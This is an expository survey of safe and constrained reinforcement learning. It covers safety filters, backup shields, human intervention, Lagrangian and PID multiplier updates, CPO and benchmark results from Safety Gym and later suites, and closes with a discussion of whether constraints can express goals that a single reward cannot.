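Murali and colleagues describe the procedure for a Mars rover that must avoid steep ground. Suppose the rover's measurements show that the slope at one spot is at most 20 degrees, and that slopes in the area can't change by more than 3 degrees per metre. Every spot within 3 metres then has a slope of at most 29 degrees. If the limit is 29 degrees, the rover can certify all of those spots as safe without visiting them. It also checks that it can reach each new spot and get back through certified ground. Next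 it goes to a certified spot at the edge of the known area, choosing the one where its estimate is least certain, and takes another measurement. Once it has reduced the uncertainty enough, it looks for the best policy inside the certified area.

The computing time of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so Murali and colleagues replaced it with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which is faster to compute. They compared the two methods in a simulation on a 40-by-40 grid of real Martian terrain, a sixth of which was steeper than 29 degrees. While exploring, their method never entered unsafe ground and took 0.79 seconds of computing, while the Gaussian-process method entered it once and took 10.73 seconds. The final policy earned a mean reward of 0.98 with their method and 0.57 with the Gaussian process.

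The paper also reports that the new method certified 1,979 safe states and the older one 674. A 40-by-40 grid has only 1,600 cells, so the first number can't be a count of different cells. A single violation on one simulated landscape is little evidence that one approach is safer than the other. The speed advantage is more convincing, because it follows from the mathematics and appeared in a second test on an artificial grid.

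The method that needs less computation guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the rover never enters unsafe ground. The guarantee holds only if the rover knows where each action will take it, starts in a safe area and has a correct bound on how sharply the terrain can change. A hidden cliff would violate the last assumption. The rover also can't cross unsafe ground to reach a better area beyond it, so the policy it finds may be far from the best safe one.

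An agent that doesn't know how it moves has to learn that safely too. Vignola and colleagues randomly draw many models of the robot's motion that are plausible given the data so far, and accept a policy only if its expected cost stays under a slightly tightened limit in every model. With enough models, at least one is probably close to the truth, so the policy should keep to the limit on the real robot too. The method requires a reasonable initial model and at least one policy that is safe under every possibility that model allows. The guarantee covers the expected cost of each training episode, so the crashing delivery robot would still satisfy it.

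They tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions a second and had to get past a barrier of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. They first prepared the system with recordings of real drives, then let the car continue learning on the track in three runs. It improved on its initial policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout, while a version that relied on the average of its cost estimates had higher costs. Their proof covers only Gaussian processes, but they used neural networks for the car.

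### Backup and recovery policies

A backup policy is a simple controller that may be poor at the task but can bring the system back to safety. It makes safety easier to prove because engineers can analyse the backup instead of the complicated learned policy.

In Goodall's version, the engineer supplies the backup and an invariant set, which is a region that the system never leaves while the backup is in control. Each time the learned policy proposes an action, the shield predicts what would happen if the system took that action and then followed the backup for a fixed number of steps. A Gaussian process supplies the predictions and their margins of error. If the whole predicted range stays safe and ends inside the invariant set, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the backup takes over. It should still be able to reach the invariant set safely, because the shield allowed the previous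 action only after predicting that it could.

The guarantee limits the total risk to the sum of the risks at each step. In a simulated hopping task with 1,000 steps, Goodall allowed a 0.01% chance of failure per step, so the total chance of failure was at most 10%. This limit assumes the margins of error are correct.

Goodall tested the method on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs on each. The comparison included CPO and a Lagrangian method, both of which limit only the average cost. Four of the tasks show the range of results at the end of training:

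| Task | Backup shield: return, safety probability | CPO | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole at a target speed | 30.7, 100% | 152.0, 98% | 171.0, 81% |
| Avoiding a badly placed obstacle | 22.9, 100% | 15.3, 94% | 34.2, 0% |
| Driving with a speed limit | 23.0, 100% | 22.9, 97% | 22.9, 0% |
| Hopping | 1,000, 100% | 1,005, 98% | 624, 0% |

The backup shield was completely safe at the end of training on all ten tasks. It did not reduce return on the driving task, but on the pole-balancing task it lost most of the return that the other methods achieved. The comparison isn't quite fair, as Goodall acknowledges, because only the shield had a backup controller and an invariant set prepared in advance. There were some violations early in training, because the safety guarantee assumes reliable margins of error and the Gaussian process did not yet have enough data to provide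 them.

The shield failed in another way on the hopping task, overriding the learned policy at every step so that the backup controlled the robot the whole time. The robot still collected the full 1,000 points for staying upright. The invariant set was too small for hopping, and Goodall describes finding larger ones for complex robots as an open problem.

If no backup controller exists, the agent can learn one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes Recovery RL, which trains a second policy to take over when the main one is likely to enter an unsafe state. The textbook recommends this approach when danger is easier to recognise than the best behaviour. But Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical guarantee of safety for it, and Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, object that learning to estimate danger requires examples of unsafe transitions.

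Lim and colleagues propose that the agent avoid all unsafe states while it learns. A separate policy, which may be mediocre but must stay in the safe set, collects the experience. The agent learns from this experience, with a penalty for straying far from that policy. The method requires such a policy to be available and to act randomly enough to reveal better behavior. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that staying strictly within the safe set can be difficult, and in practice they allow a small probability of leaving it. A policy that imitates safe recordings can still do something unsafe when it runs on its own.

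### Human intervention

A person can also act as the filter by watching the agent and blocking dangerous actions. This requires no mathematical model or explicit cost function, and the person may recognise hazards the designers did not anticipate. It offers no formal guarantee, because it depends on the person noticing the danger in time.

Training also takes far more steps than anyone can comfortably watch. At one action per second, a million steps take more than eleven days without a break. The race car makes 60 decisions a second, so a person who reacts in a quarter of a second is 15 actions late. The person then needs a stop button and a backup policy that can stop the car safely.

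To save labour, a classifier can learn to imitate the decisions of the person who blocks dangerous actions, then take over the watching. Each blocked action gives the classifier an example of danger without an accident. It may still fail to recognise kinds of danger that never came up while the person was watching.

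## How does an agent learn under constraints, and how well does it keep them?

To keep rescues down to one in ten steps, the can-collecting robot has to learn a policy that meets the limit on average, since a filter can't check an average from a single action. The usual approach is the Lagrangian method, which penalizes the agent for each unit of cost and adjusts the penalty until the cost settles at its limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the size of the penalty, as a learned price for violating the constraint. The rule for adjusting the multiplier fits on one line, but agents that follow it often break their limits many times before the multiplier settles.

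### From a limit to a price

Take a single cost to begin with. For a policy π with expected return J_R(π) and expected cost J_C(π), and a limit d, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Imagine a game in which one player picks the policy to make L as large as possible, and a second player then picks the multiplier λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit by even a little, the second player can choose an enormous λ and push L toward minus infinity. If the policy stays within the limit, the second player can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the return. The first player therefore does best with the feasible policy that has the highest return, so the constrained problem is the same as

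max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) ].

With several costs, each has its own multiplier. If the multipliers stay fixed for a moment, the limits are constants that no policy can change, and what remains is the expected return under a combined reward,

R − Σ λ_k C_k.

Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise this. To update a multiplier, we take a small step in the direction that lowers L. Because L changes with λ at the rate −(J_C − d), the step is

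λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is the learning rate. The maximum with zero stops the price from becoming a payment for causing harm.

Suppose a delivery robot is allowed to bump into things on at most 10% of its steps, and η is 2. Its first policy bumps into something on 25% of steps, so λ rises from 0 to 2 × (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.30. After more training with this penalty, the rate falls to 5%, and λ drops by 2 × 0.05 to 0.20, which lets the robot be a little less careful.

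In practice, the policy takes only a small step between updates of λ. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes a typical loop. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, the software estimates the cost and updates λ, and the policy then moves slightly toward a higher combined reward. Stooke and colleagues divide the combined objective by 1 + λ to keep a large λ from making the steps too big. Like Roy and colleagues, they also train separate networks to predict future reward and future cost, because a single network that predicted the combined reward would be out of date every time λ changed.

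### Does the right price exist?

Training reverses the order of the game by first setting the Lagrange multiplier, which is the weight on the constraint, and then optimizing the policy for that multiplier. The reversed game always has a value at least as high as the original, and any difference between the two is the duality gap. If there is a gap, no multiplier leads to the solution of the constrained problem.

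Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under certain conditions, constrained Markov decision processes have no duality gap. The can-collecting robot shows how this works. If it pays λ cans for each rescue, with a limit of 0.1 rescues per step, the value of the reversed game is the largest possible value of

cans per step − λ(rescues per step − 0.1).

At λ = 0.5, the best policy always searches on a low battery, and the value is 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 1.425. At λ = 3, it never does, and the value is 1.63. The value is lowest at λ = 2/3, where it equals 1.40, the reward of the best feasible policy.

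The result depends on two conditions. First, at least one policy must have a cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). The robot meets this condition because it can avoid rescues altogether. Second, the agent must be able to choose from a rich enough set of policies, including random ones. If the robot could only always search or never search, its best feasible policy would collect 1.33 cans a step, while the reversed game would still have a value of 1.40. Random policies close this gap because they can achieve all the combinations of reward and cost between the two extremes.

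A neural network can represent only some policies, so Paternain and colleagues proved a weaker result for deep reinforcement learning, that the duality gap is small if the network can closely approximate any policy. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* credits a separate 2026 paper with proving that the gap is zero in a broad class of problems with limits on long-run averages.

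When the duality gap is zero, a right multiplier λ exists, but this doesn't give us a way to find the right policy. At λ = 2/3, every policy in the robot's table earns the same combined reward, so the multiplier alone doesn't determine which policy is right. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) also point out in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* that some convergence proofs require the algorithm to solve a complete unconstrained problem at every iteration, which is rarely practical.

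### Why the price overshoots

Suppose the robot does solve the whole problem each time, so that it always has the best policy for the current price. With η at 2 and a limit of 0.1, training goes like this:

| Round | λ | Searches on a low battery | Rescues per step | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | Always | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | Always | 0.25 | 0.90 |
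| 4 | 0.90 | Never | 0 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.70 | Never | 0 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.50 | Always | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.80 | Never | 0 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.60 | Always | 0.25 | 0.90 |

Rounds 4 to 8 then repeat forever. The robot always searches in two of every five rounds, so over the cycle it averages 0.1 rescues and 1.4 cans per step. These averages are exactly right, but no single policy achieves them. Whenever training stops, the designer gets either a robot that never takes the risk or one that needs a rescue every fourth step. A smaller η makes λ swing less, but the policy still jumps between the same two extremes.

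Szepesvári uses an even simpler case in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. There is one state and two actions, and x is the probability of taking the first action. The problem is to minimise x subject to x ≥ 1/2, so the answer is obviously 1/2. The Lagrangian, which the agent now minimises, is

x + λ(1/2 − x).

If λ is below 1, the best x is 0. If λ is above 1, the best x is 1. At λ = 1, every x is equally good. Szepesvári simulated the two updates with step sizes that shrank at different speeds, and only the variable whose steps shrank faster settled. When that variable was x, it settled at 1/2. When it was λ, x kept swinging between 0 and 1.

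According to Szepesvári, almost every paper on learning in CMDPs that updates the policy and the multiplier at different speeds updates the multiplier more slowly. He argues that this can't work and recommends updating the multiplier faster than the policy. He admits that he had not seen a complete analysis of his proposal, and that its slow, oscillating convergence on an easy problem is worrying.

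Stooke and colleagues report that convergence proofs for the Lagrangian method have relied on a multiplier that changes slowly. The proofs and the counterexample can both be correct, because the proofs make extra assumptions and the counterexample is an extreme case in which every policy is equally good when the multiplier has the right value. But even where the proofs apply, a slow multiplier may let the policy violate the constraint many times before the penalty takes full effect, as Stooke and colleagues note.

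They explain the overshoot by comparing the multiplier to an integral controller, a device that responds to the accumulated error rather than the present one. If a robot has been over its limit for a hundred updates, λ has grown the whole time. When the cost comes down to the limit, λ stops growing, but it is at its peak. It starts to fall only once the cost is below the limit, and while it remains large it pushes the cost well below. In one of their experiments, the cost and the multiplier oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

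The mathematics is that of a spring. If we treat the updates in Szepesvári's example as continuous motion and ignore the bounds on x and λ, x changes at the rate λ − 1 and λ changes at the rate α(1/2 − x), where α is the multiplier's learning rate. Together these give

acceleration of x = −α(x − 1/2),

which describes a weight on a frictionless spring, swinging around 1/2 forever. Most problems have some friction, which comes from the curvature of the reward and the cost. This example has none because both are straight lines.

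### Steadying the price

Stooke and colleagues added friction. They borrowed the proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, which engineers use in everything from thermostats to aircraft, and set the multiplier by

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Δ is the current excess over the limit, J_C − d. I is the running total of Δ, which can't go below zero, and ∂ is how much the cost has risen since the last update, or zero if it has fallen. The designer chooses the weights K_P, K_I and K_D. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method.

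For the delivery robot with its 10% limit, suppose three successive batches have bump rates of 25%, 5% and 9%:

| Measured rate | λ with K_I = 2 only | λ with K_I = 2 and K_P = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 9% | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The proportional term makes the multiplier rise faster when the robot is over the limit and fall faster when it is under. In the third batch, the rate is climbing back toward 10%, and the multiplier with the proportional term is already rising while the ordinary one is still falling. A derivative term with K_D = 2 would add another 0.08 to the multiplier in that batch, before the robot breaks its limit again. In the spring equation, the proportional term adds a drag that grows with speed, so x settles at 1/2.

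Stooke and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots from Safety Gym. With the ordinary method, costs in most environments either oscillated or responded slowly and overshot the limit. Raising the multiplier's learning rate removed the oscillations but reduced the return, because λ jumped between extremes and left the agent little chance to learn the task. With proportional control, costs were steady and returns stayed high over a much wider range of learning rates. In one task, only the version with derivative control avoided overshoot.

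The advantage has not appeared in every comparison. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after a lot of tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a series of goals, costs during training were:

| Method | Mean cost per episode | Exceeded in 10% of episodes | Exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
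| PID Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The PID version had a slightly lower mean but a worse tail. The paper's own method, Sauté, changes the problem by adding the agent's remaining safety allowance to its state and aiming to stay within it in every episode. It scored about as well on the task as the others, with almost no safety cost. A better controller for the multiplier can improve only how well the agent keeps to a limit on the average, and the Sauté result suggests that on some tasks a stricter requirement reduces task performance very little.

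Some of the trouble comes from how the software measures cost. Roy and colleagues found that if they updated multipliers very often, using samples from earlier versions of the policy, λ overshot badly because the samples reflected behaviour the agent had already abandoned. If they waited for enough fresh samples before each update, learning took longer. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) points out that when the limit is tight and the first policy is very unsafe, the running total in a PID controller grows so fast that it takes a long time to come down. The paper replaces the total with a weighted average that gives old excesses less weight over time. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller, which estimates the disturbances that learning causes and compensates for them.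 This controller includes the ordinary and PID updates as special cases, and it reduced oscillation in simulation.

### An old method in disguise

PID control of the multiplier worked in experiments before anyone had much theory for it. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, supplied some by showing that the version without the derivative term is closely related to a technique from 1969. The augmented Lagrangian method adds a penalty on the square of the violation to the usual one. Each step then behaves as if the price were

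λ + c × (present violation),

where c is the weight of the squared penalty. A PI controller also sets the price to an accumulated total plus a multiple of the present violation. For constraints that must hold exactly, such as "the rate must equal 10%", the two methods take the policy through the same sequence of steps, provided they start from matching values and the weights agree. For limits such as "at most 10%", the paths can differ, but the two methods have the same stable end points.

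This matters because the ordinary Lagrangian method can miss some solutions. With neural networks, the Lagrangian may curve the wrong way at a solution, so an algorithm that starts nearby moves away from it. The squared penalty corrects the curvature. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that PI control with a large enough proportional weight can settle at every local solution that meets some standard conditions, and only at those solutions. A larger weight also damps oscillations, but too large a weight slows learning. Nobody can calculate the right value in advance, so designers have to tune it, though they can borrow schedules developed for the older method.

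The equivalence holds only if the policy takes a single gradient step for each update of the multiplier. Popular algorithms like Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) usually take many, and in that case Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly. Their theorems also assume the size of the violation is known, but an agent has to estimate it from a batch of noisy episodes. So the theory explains why proportional control should help, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular robot will keep its limit.

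The alternative is to penalise violations without adjusting λ. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* notes that each change in λ changes the reward the agent is trying to learn, which makes the agent's progress harder to analyse. Its algorithm adds the running total of violations to the agent's state and uses a fixed rule to set the penalty for a further violation based on that total. In problems with finitely many states, the total violation over T steps grows roughly in proportion to √T. The best earlier efficient method for a comparable setting had a bound proportional to T^(2/3). For a million steps, ignoring constants, these are 1,000 and 10,000 respectively.

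### Limiting every update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) handles the constraint at each update instead of carrying a price from one update to the next. It extends Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that changes the policy only a little at a time. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, set out the problem that CPO solves to get from the current policy πₖ to the next one:

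maximise the expected reward advantage of π, subject to
D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ and J_C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d.

An advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than what the policy would do on average. A_C is the cost version, so a positive value means the action adds cost. D measures how differently the two policies choose actions, and δ limits that difference to a small amount. If the current discounted cost is 22, the limit is 25 and γ is 0.99, the new policy's actions may add at most 0.03 in cost advantage per step, since 0.03 / 0.01 = 3.

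CPO has to keep the new policy close to the old one because it predicts the new policy's cost from the states that the old policy visited. A very different policy would visit other states, and the prediction could be badly wrong. If CPO solved each update problem exactly, its theory would bound how far the new policy could exceed the cost limit. Mestres and colleagues explain that exact updates take too much computation, so the practical version uses linear approximations of the objective and constraint, which can allow violations.

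A related method, projection-based CPO (PCPO), updates the policy in two steps. It first improves the reward as though there were no constraint. If the result breaks the limit, it then moves to the closest policy that satisfies an approximate version of the constraint. This resembles safety filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, but PCPO corrects the whole policy. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the projection made a simulated drone much safer but reduced its reward. On several other robots it made the policy slightly less safe, and on a six-jointed arm it reduced reward without improving safety.

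Interior-point methods add a penalty that grows without limit as the cost approaches its bound. In theory, a policy that starts out safe stays safe, but Stooke and colleagues point out that training normally starts from a random policy that isn't safe.

Mestres and colleagues propose a method with a more explicit guarantee for each update. They calculate how many episodes the agent must collect for a feasible policy to remain feasible after an update, with a probability the designer chooses. The guarantee covers only expected cost. The method can also recover from a policy slightly over the limit and reuse episodes from earlier policies. Their simulations cover only a navigation problem and a pole balanced on a cart.

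### What Safety Gym found in 2019

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym partly to find out which of these methods worked. It has three simulated robots: Point, which turns and drives on a flat surface; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and twelve controls. Each robot's task is to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box. It has to avoid things around it, such as marked hazard areas, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. The software rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe route.

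With two levels of difficulty, this makes 18 constrained environments. The cost is 1 for any step with an unsafe interaction. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the limit on average cost per episode was 25, so a feasible policy is unsafe on at most 2.5% of steps on average. Ray and colleagues measured the average return, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate over all of training. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three runs in each environment.

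These were the average scores in 2019, as percentages of what the ordinary PPO algorithm, which ignores costs, scored:

| Algorithm | Return | Excess over the limit, end of training | Cost rate, whole of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO, no constraint | 109.4% | 113.2% | 100.4% |
| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
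| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |

The Lagrangian methods brought cost close to the limit but lost most of the return. CPO kept most of the return but removed less than half of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues proposed ranking any agent that keeps its limit above any that breaks it, and the Lagrangian methods clearly won under that ranking. A designer willing to accept some violations in exchange for a robot that does its task might have ranked them differently.

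The result surprised Ray and colleagues because it contradicted the experiments in the original CPO paper. They blamed approximation errors and suggested that the new environments were harder. Their version also left out a component of the original, a learned predictor of failures. Control theory suggests another possible reason. CPO recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update, so if its cost predictions are always slightly too low, nothing corrects them. A Lagrange multiplier keeps rising while the measured cost is over the limit, whatever the cause, so it can remove a persistent error, although the same accumulation makes it overshoot.

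Both approaches did poorly on Doggo, the hardest robot. PPO-Lagrangian had a normalised return of 0, and CPO's excess cost was slightly higher than that of PPO with no constraint. Ordinary algorithms could teach Doggo to walk, and constrained ones could steer the simple Point robot safely, but no constrained method could reliably teach Doggo to walk safely. These scores are seven years old and came from hand-tuned algorithms, so they show where the field started rather than what constrained learning can do today.

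### Later benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues compared seven constrained methods in *GUARD*, using robots that included drones, arms and a humanoid. All seven were built on TRPO, which made the comparison fairer. The results broadly matched those from Safety Gym: Lagrangian methods generally had the lowest costs but sacrificed reward on complex robots, while CPO and related methods kept the reward but broke the limits more. Filters that corrected individual actions using a learned model of cost worked well on simple robots but failed on complicated ones such as a four-legged "ant", where the model was inaccurate.

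GUARD set the cost limit at zero, and CPO, PCPO and the Lagrangian methods had difficulty reaching it. A zero limit is especially hard for a Lagrange multiplier. Because the cost can never be negative, the update can raise λ but never lower it. No policy can have a cost strictly below the limit, so Slater's condition fails and the usual proof of a zero duality gap no longer applies. This may partly explain why the Lagrangian agents gave up so much reward.

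In 2023, Ji and colleagues released Safety-Gymnasium, an updated and extended version of Safety Gym. New algorithms still fail on some of its tasks. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced two methods that can reuse old experience and tested them in eight Safety-Gymnasium environments. Both reduced costs about as much as CPO or more, with much higher returns. But neither found a feasible policy in two of the environments, one where a car presses buttons and one where the Point robot reaches goals.

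In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) moved the whole simulation onto graphics processors, which made training up to 200 times faster than on comparable benchmarks. They could therefore train each agent for 500 million steps and repeat most experiments ten times. The uncertainty in their results shrank quickly up to about five repetitions, which suggests that the 2019 study's three runs per environment were too few to compare algorithms on a single task.

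Seven methods were tested on eight tasks, again with a limit of 25, and none was best on every task. The methods included an ordinary Lagrangian method, the PID version, Sauté and a fixed penalty. Agents that had to work from camera images mostly failed to learn safe policies. The usual test instead gives the agent direct readings of where the hazards are, which a robot outside a simulator rarely has.

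The main results in *CRAX* are averages over 128 episodes with the final policy. That is reasonable for a robot that trains in a simulator before it is deployed, but it leaves out what the agent did while learning, which Tomilin and colleagues report separately. Ray and colleagues pointed out that an agent learning by trial and error, without a model of the world or a memory of old experience, has to keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them, so violations during training are to be expected.

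An average over training may also not show how long the agent stays over its limit. *CSPO* (2026) therefore counts how often the average cost exceeds the limit and how many rounds of training the agent needs to get back under it. Its method had smaller swings in cost than the Lagrangian methods it was compared with, and generally got back under the limit faster. The violation count leaves out the first 30% of training, when an untrained robot is likely to do the most damage.

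## Can constraints express goals that a single reward cannot?

The Lagrangian method trains the agent on one combined reward and keeps adjusting its weights. For some goals, using the final weights from the start can't replace the constraints, because no single reward makes the wanted policy better than all the others. The clearest cases involve policies that act partly at random, so how much these cases matter in practice depends partly on whether anyone wants such a policy.

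### The reward hypothesis

In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives. If this is right, constraints may be convenient, but a well-chosen reward could always replace them.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* tests this by asking whether we can always rewrite a CMDP as an MDP with the same states and actions. We can't, and Szepesvári needs only two states to prove it. On the left, the agent can stay or move right. On the right, it can only stay. Each action produces a reward and a second signal, which is a cost with its sign reversed:

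| Action | Reward | Second signal |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the left | 0 | 0 |
| Move from left to right | +1 | −1 |
| Stay on the right | +1 | +1 |

The agent has to maximise its expected reward while keeping the second signal at zero or above on average. Set the discount factor to 0, so that only the first action counts, and suppose the agent starts on the left 75% of the time. If it stays there with probability p, then

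expected reward = 0.75(1 − p) + 0.25 = 1 − 0.75p,
expected second signal = −0.75(1 − p) + 0.25 = 0.75p − 0.5.

The constraint requires p to be at least 2/3. Reward falls as p rises, so the best choice is exactly 2/3, which earns 0.5. No deterministic policy, meaning one that never chooses at random, does as well within the constraint. Always moving right earns 1 but breaks the constraint, and always staying earns only 0.25.

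If we add the second signal to the reward with a weight λ, moving on the left is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0. The agent always moves if λ is below 1 and always stays if λ is above 1. At λ = 1, the optimal value of the multiplier, every policy scores 0.5, so the right policy is optimal but so are all the wrong ones. No other reward on these states and actions would do better, because the expected score is always a straight line in p, which is either flat or highest at one end, where the policy is deterministic.

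Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the mistaken belief that solving the ordinary MDP given by an optimal multiplier must also solve the constrained problem. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but in this example no deterministic policy solves the constrained problem. Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average whatever she does, so always playing rock looks as good as anything else, but Bob can then switch to paper. Only random play leaves him nothing to exploit. Similarly, the right policy in the constrained problem is the one that still does well after the multiplier readjusts.

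The occupancy measures that an agent can achieve form a flat-sided solid with deterministic policies at its corners. Each reward corresponds to a direction, and its best policies are the points furthest in that direction, which always include a corner. A limit on cost cuts through the solid and makes new corners partway along the old edges, where policies are partly random. Without the limit, no reward can make one of these points the only best policy. Altman's book shows that with n constraints, some best policy chooses at random in at most n states.

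Some goals call for optimizing a convex function of the agent's occupancy measure, which describes how often it takes each action in each state, instead of adding constraints. For example, a designer may want the agent to visit every state as evenly as possible, or to match the occupancy measure of a human demonstrator. Researchers call these problems convex MDPs and count CMDPs as a special case. A fixed reward for each state and action can't express all of these goals.

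The best policy in the two-state example also depends on how often the agent starts in each state. If it starts on the left 60% of the time, it should stay there with probability 1/3, and at 50% or below it should always move. In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best for every starting distribution. Here, starts on the right leave slack in the constraint that the agent can use when it starts on the left.

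### A patrol that no weights can produce

The same failure appears in tasks that involve no danger. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that monitors two sites from a base. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to base. Its task is to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between its two available moves spends exactly a third of its time in each place, which is the best possible.

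Suppose the designer instead gives a reward of 1 for each step at the base and chooses a weight for each site. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to base every other step. That leaves half its time for the two sites, but the task requires two-thirds. If one weight is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent goes to that site and stays there. If both weights are 1, every policy earns the same reward.

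Calvo-Fullana and colleagues fixed this by making the multipliers part of the agent's state. During training, the agent learns what to do for many different values of the multipliers. While the agent is on patrol, the software keeps updating them, so a site's multiplier rises when the agent is behind on its visits and falls when it is ahead. The multipliers therefore record how much more time each site needs. If some policy can meet all the constraints with room to spare, and under some technical assumptions, the agent meets every constraint in the long run with probability 1, and its average reward is close to the best possible.

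The guarantee covers the agent's behaviour over time, not its policy at any given moment. If the software stopped updating the multipliers, the agent might stay at one site forever. The researchers also point out that averaging all the policies the agent has used would give a valid fixed policy, but with neural networks this would usually mean storing them all.

Another test of the method used a larger map with four regions, which needed 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time. All 100 runs, each of 200,000 steps, met all four requirements. The test was fairly easy, because the requirements took up only half the agent's time and there was no other reward to compete with them.

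### What counts as expressing a task?

Whether a reward can express a task depends partly on what we mean by a task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three definitions: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. Under each definition, the researchers found a task that no Markov reward (one that depends only on the agent's latest step) can express.

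One of their counterexamples can be pictured as a robot that alternately passes people in two corridors. It may keep left in both or right in both, but not left in one and right in the other. If we give each choice in each corridor a reward, left-left and right-right have the same combined score as left-right and right-left, because both pairs use the same four rewards. So if the two consistent policies share the top score, the inconsistent ones must share it too.

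Constraints can separate the consistent policies from the inconsistent ones. One constraint gives keeping left a cost of 1 in corridor A and −1 in corridor B, and requires the average cost to be at most 0. A second constraint reverses the signs. Both consistent policies satisfy both constraints, and each inconsistent policy violates one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves more generally that for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of rewards with lower limits accepts those policies and no other deterministic ones. But the corridor constraints also accept a robot that tosses a coin each time it meets someone, which is inconsistent half the time, so they work only if the designer has some other way to rule out random policies.

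Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define a task as a complete ranking of policies. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if it matches the ranking given by a weighted sum of those rewards. Their constrained objective ranks policies that miss a required score on one reward by how close they come to it, and ranks the rest by a second reward. A single reward can reproduce this ranking only if the two rewards already rank policies identically, if no policy can exceed the required score, or if every policy reaches it.

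Requiring a reward to rank all policies correctly is a strict standard. Skalse and Abate also show that there is always some reward that makes a chosen deterministic policy optimal. They prefer the stricter standard because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the objective also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly. This is a good reason to care about more than the optimum, but it doesn't show that a designer needs the entire ranking, since training on a reward that misorders a few terrible policies might still produce a good robot.

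### When the hypothesis holds

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal has to be like for a reward to express it. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which record what the agent observed and did, and between gambles over histories. A Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

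- Completeness: for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a designer who prefers A to B still does so when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: adding the same step to the start of two histories only scales the strength of the preference between them, by that step's discount factor.

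Limits on an average violate independence. Suppose a second signal must average at least zero, as in the two-state example. Option A earns a reward of 0.5 and scores 0 on the second signal. Option B earns 1 but scores −1, which violates the constraint, so the designer prefers A. Now suppose the agent gets its chosen option only half the time, and otherwise gets option C, which earns nothing but scores +1. Choosing A gives an average reward of 0.25, and choosing B gives 0.5. Both meet the constraint, so the designer switches to B.

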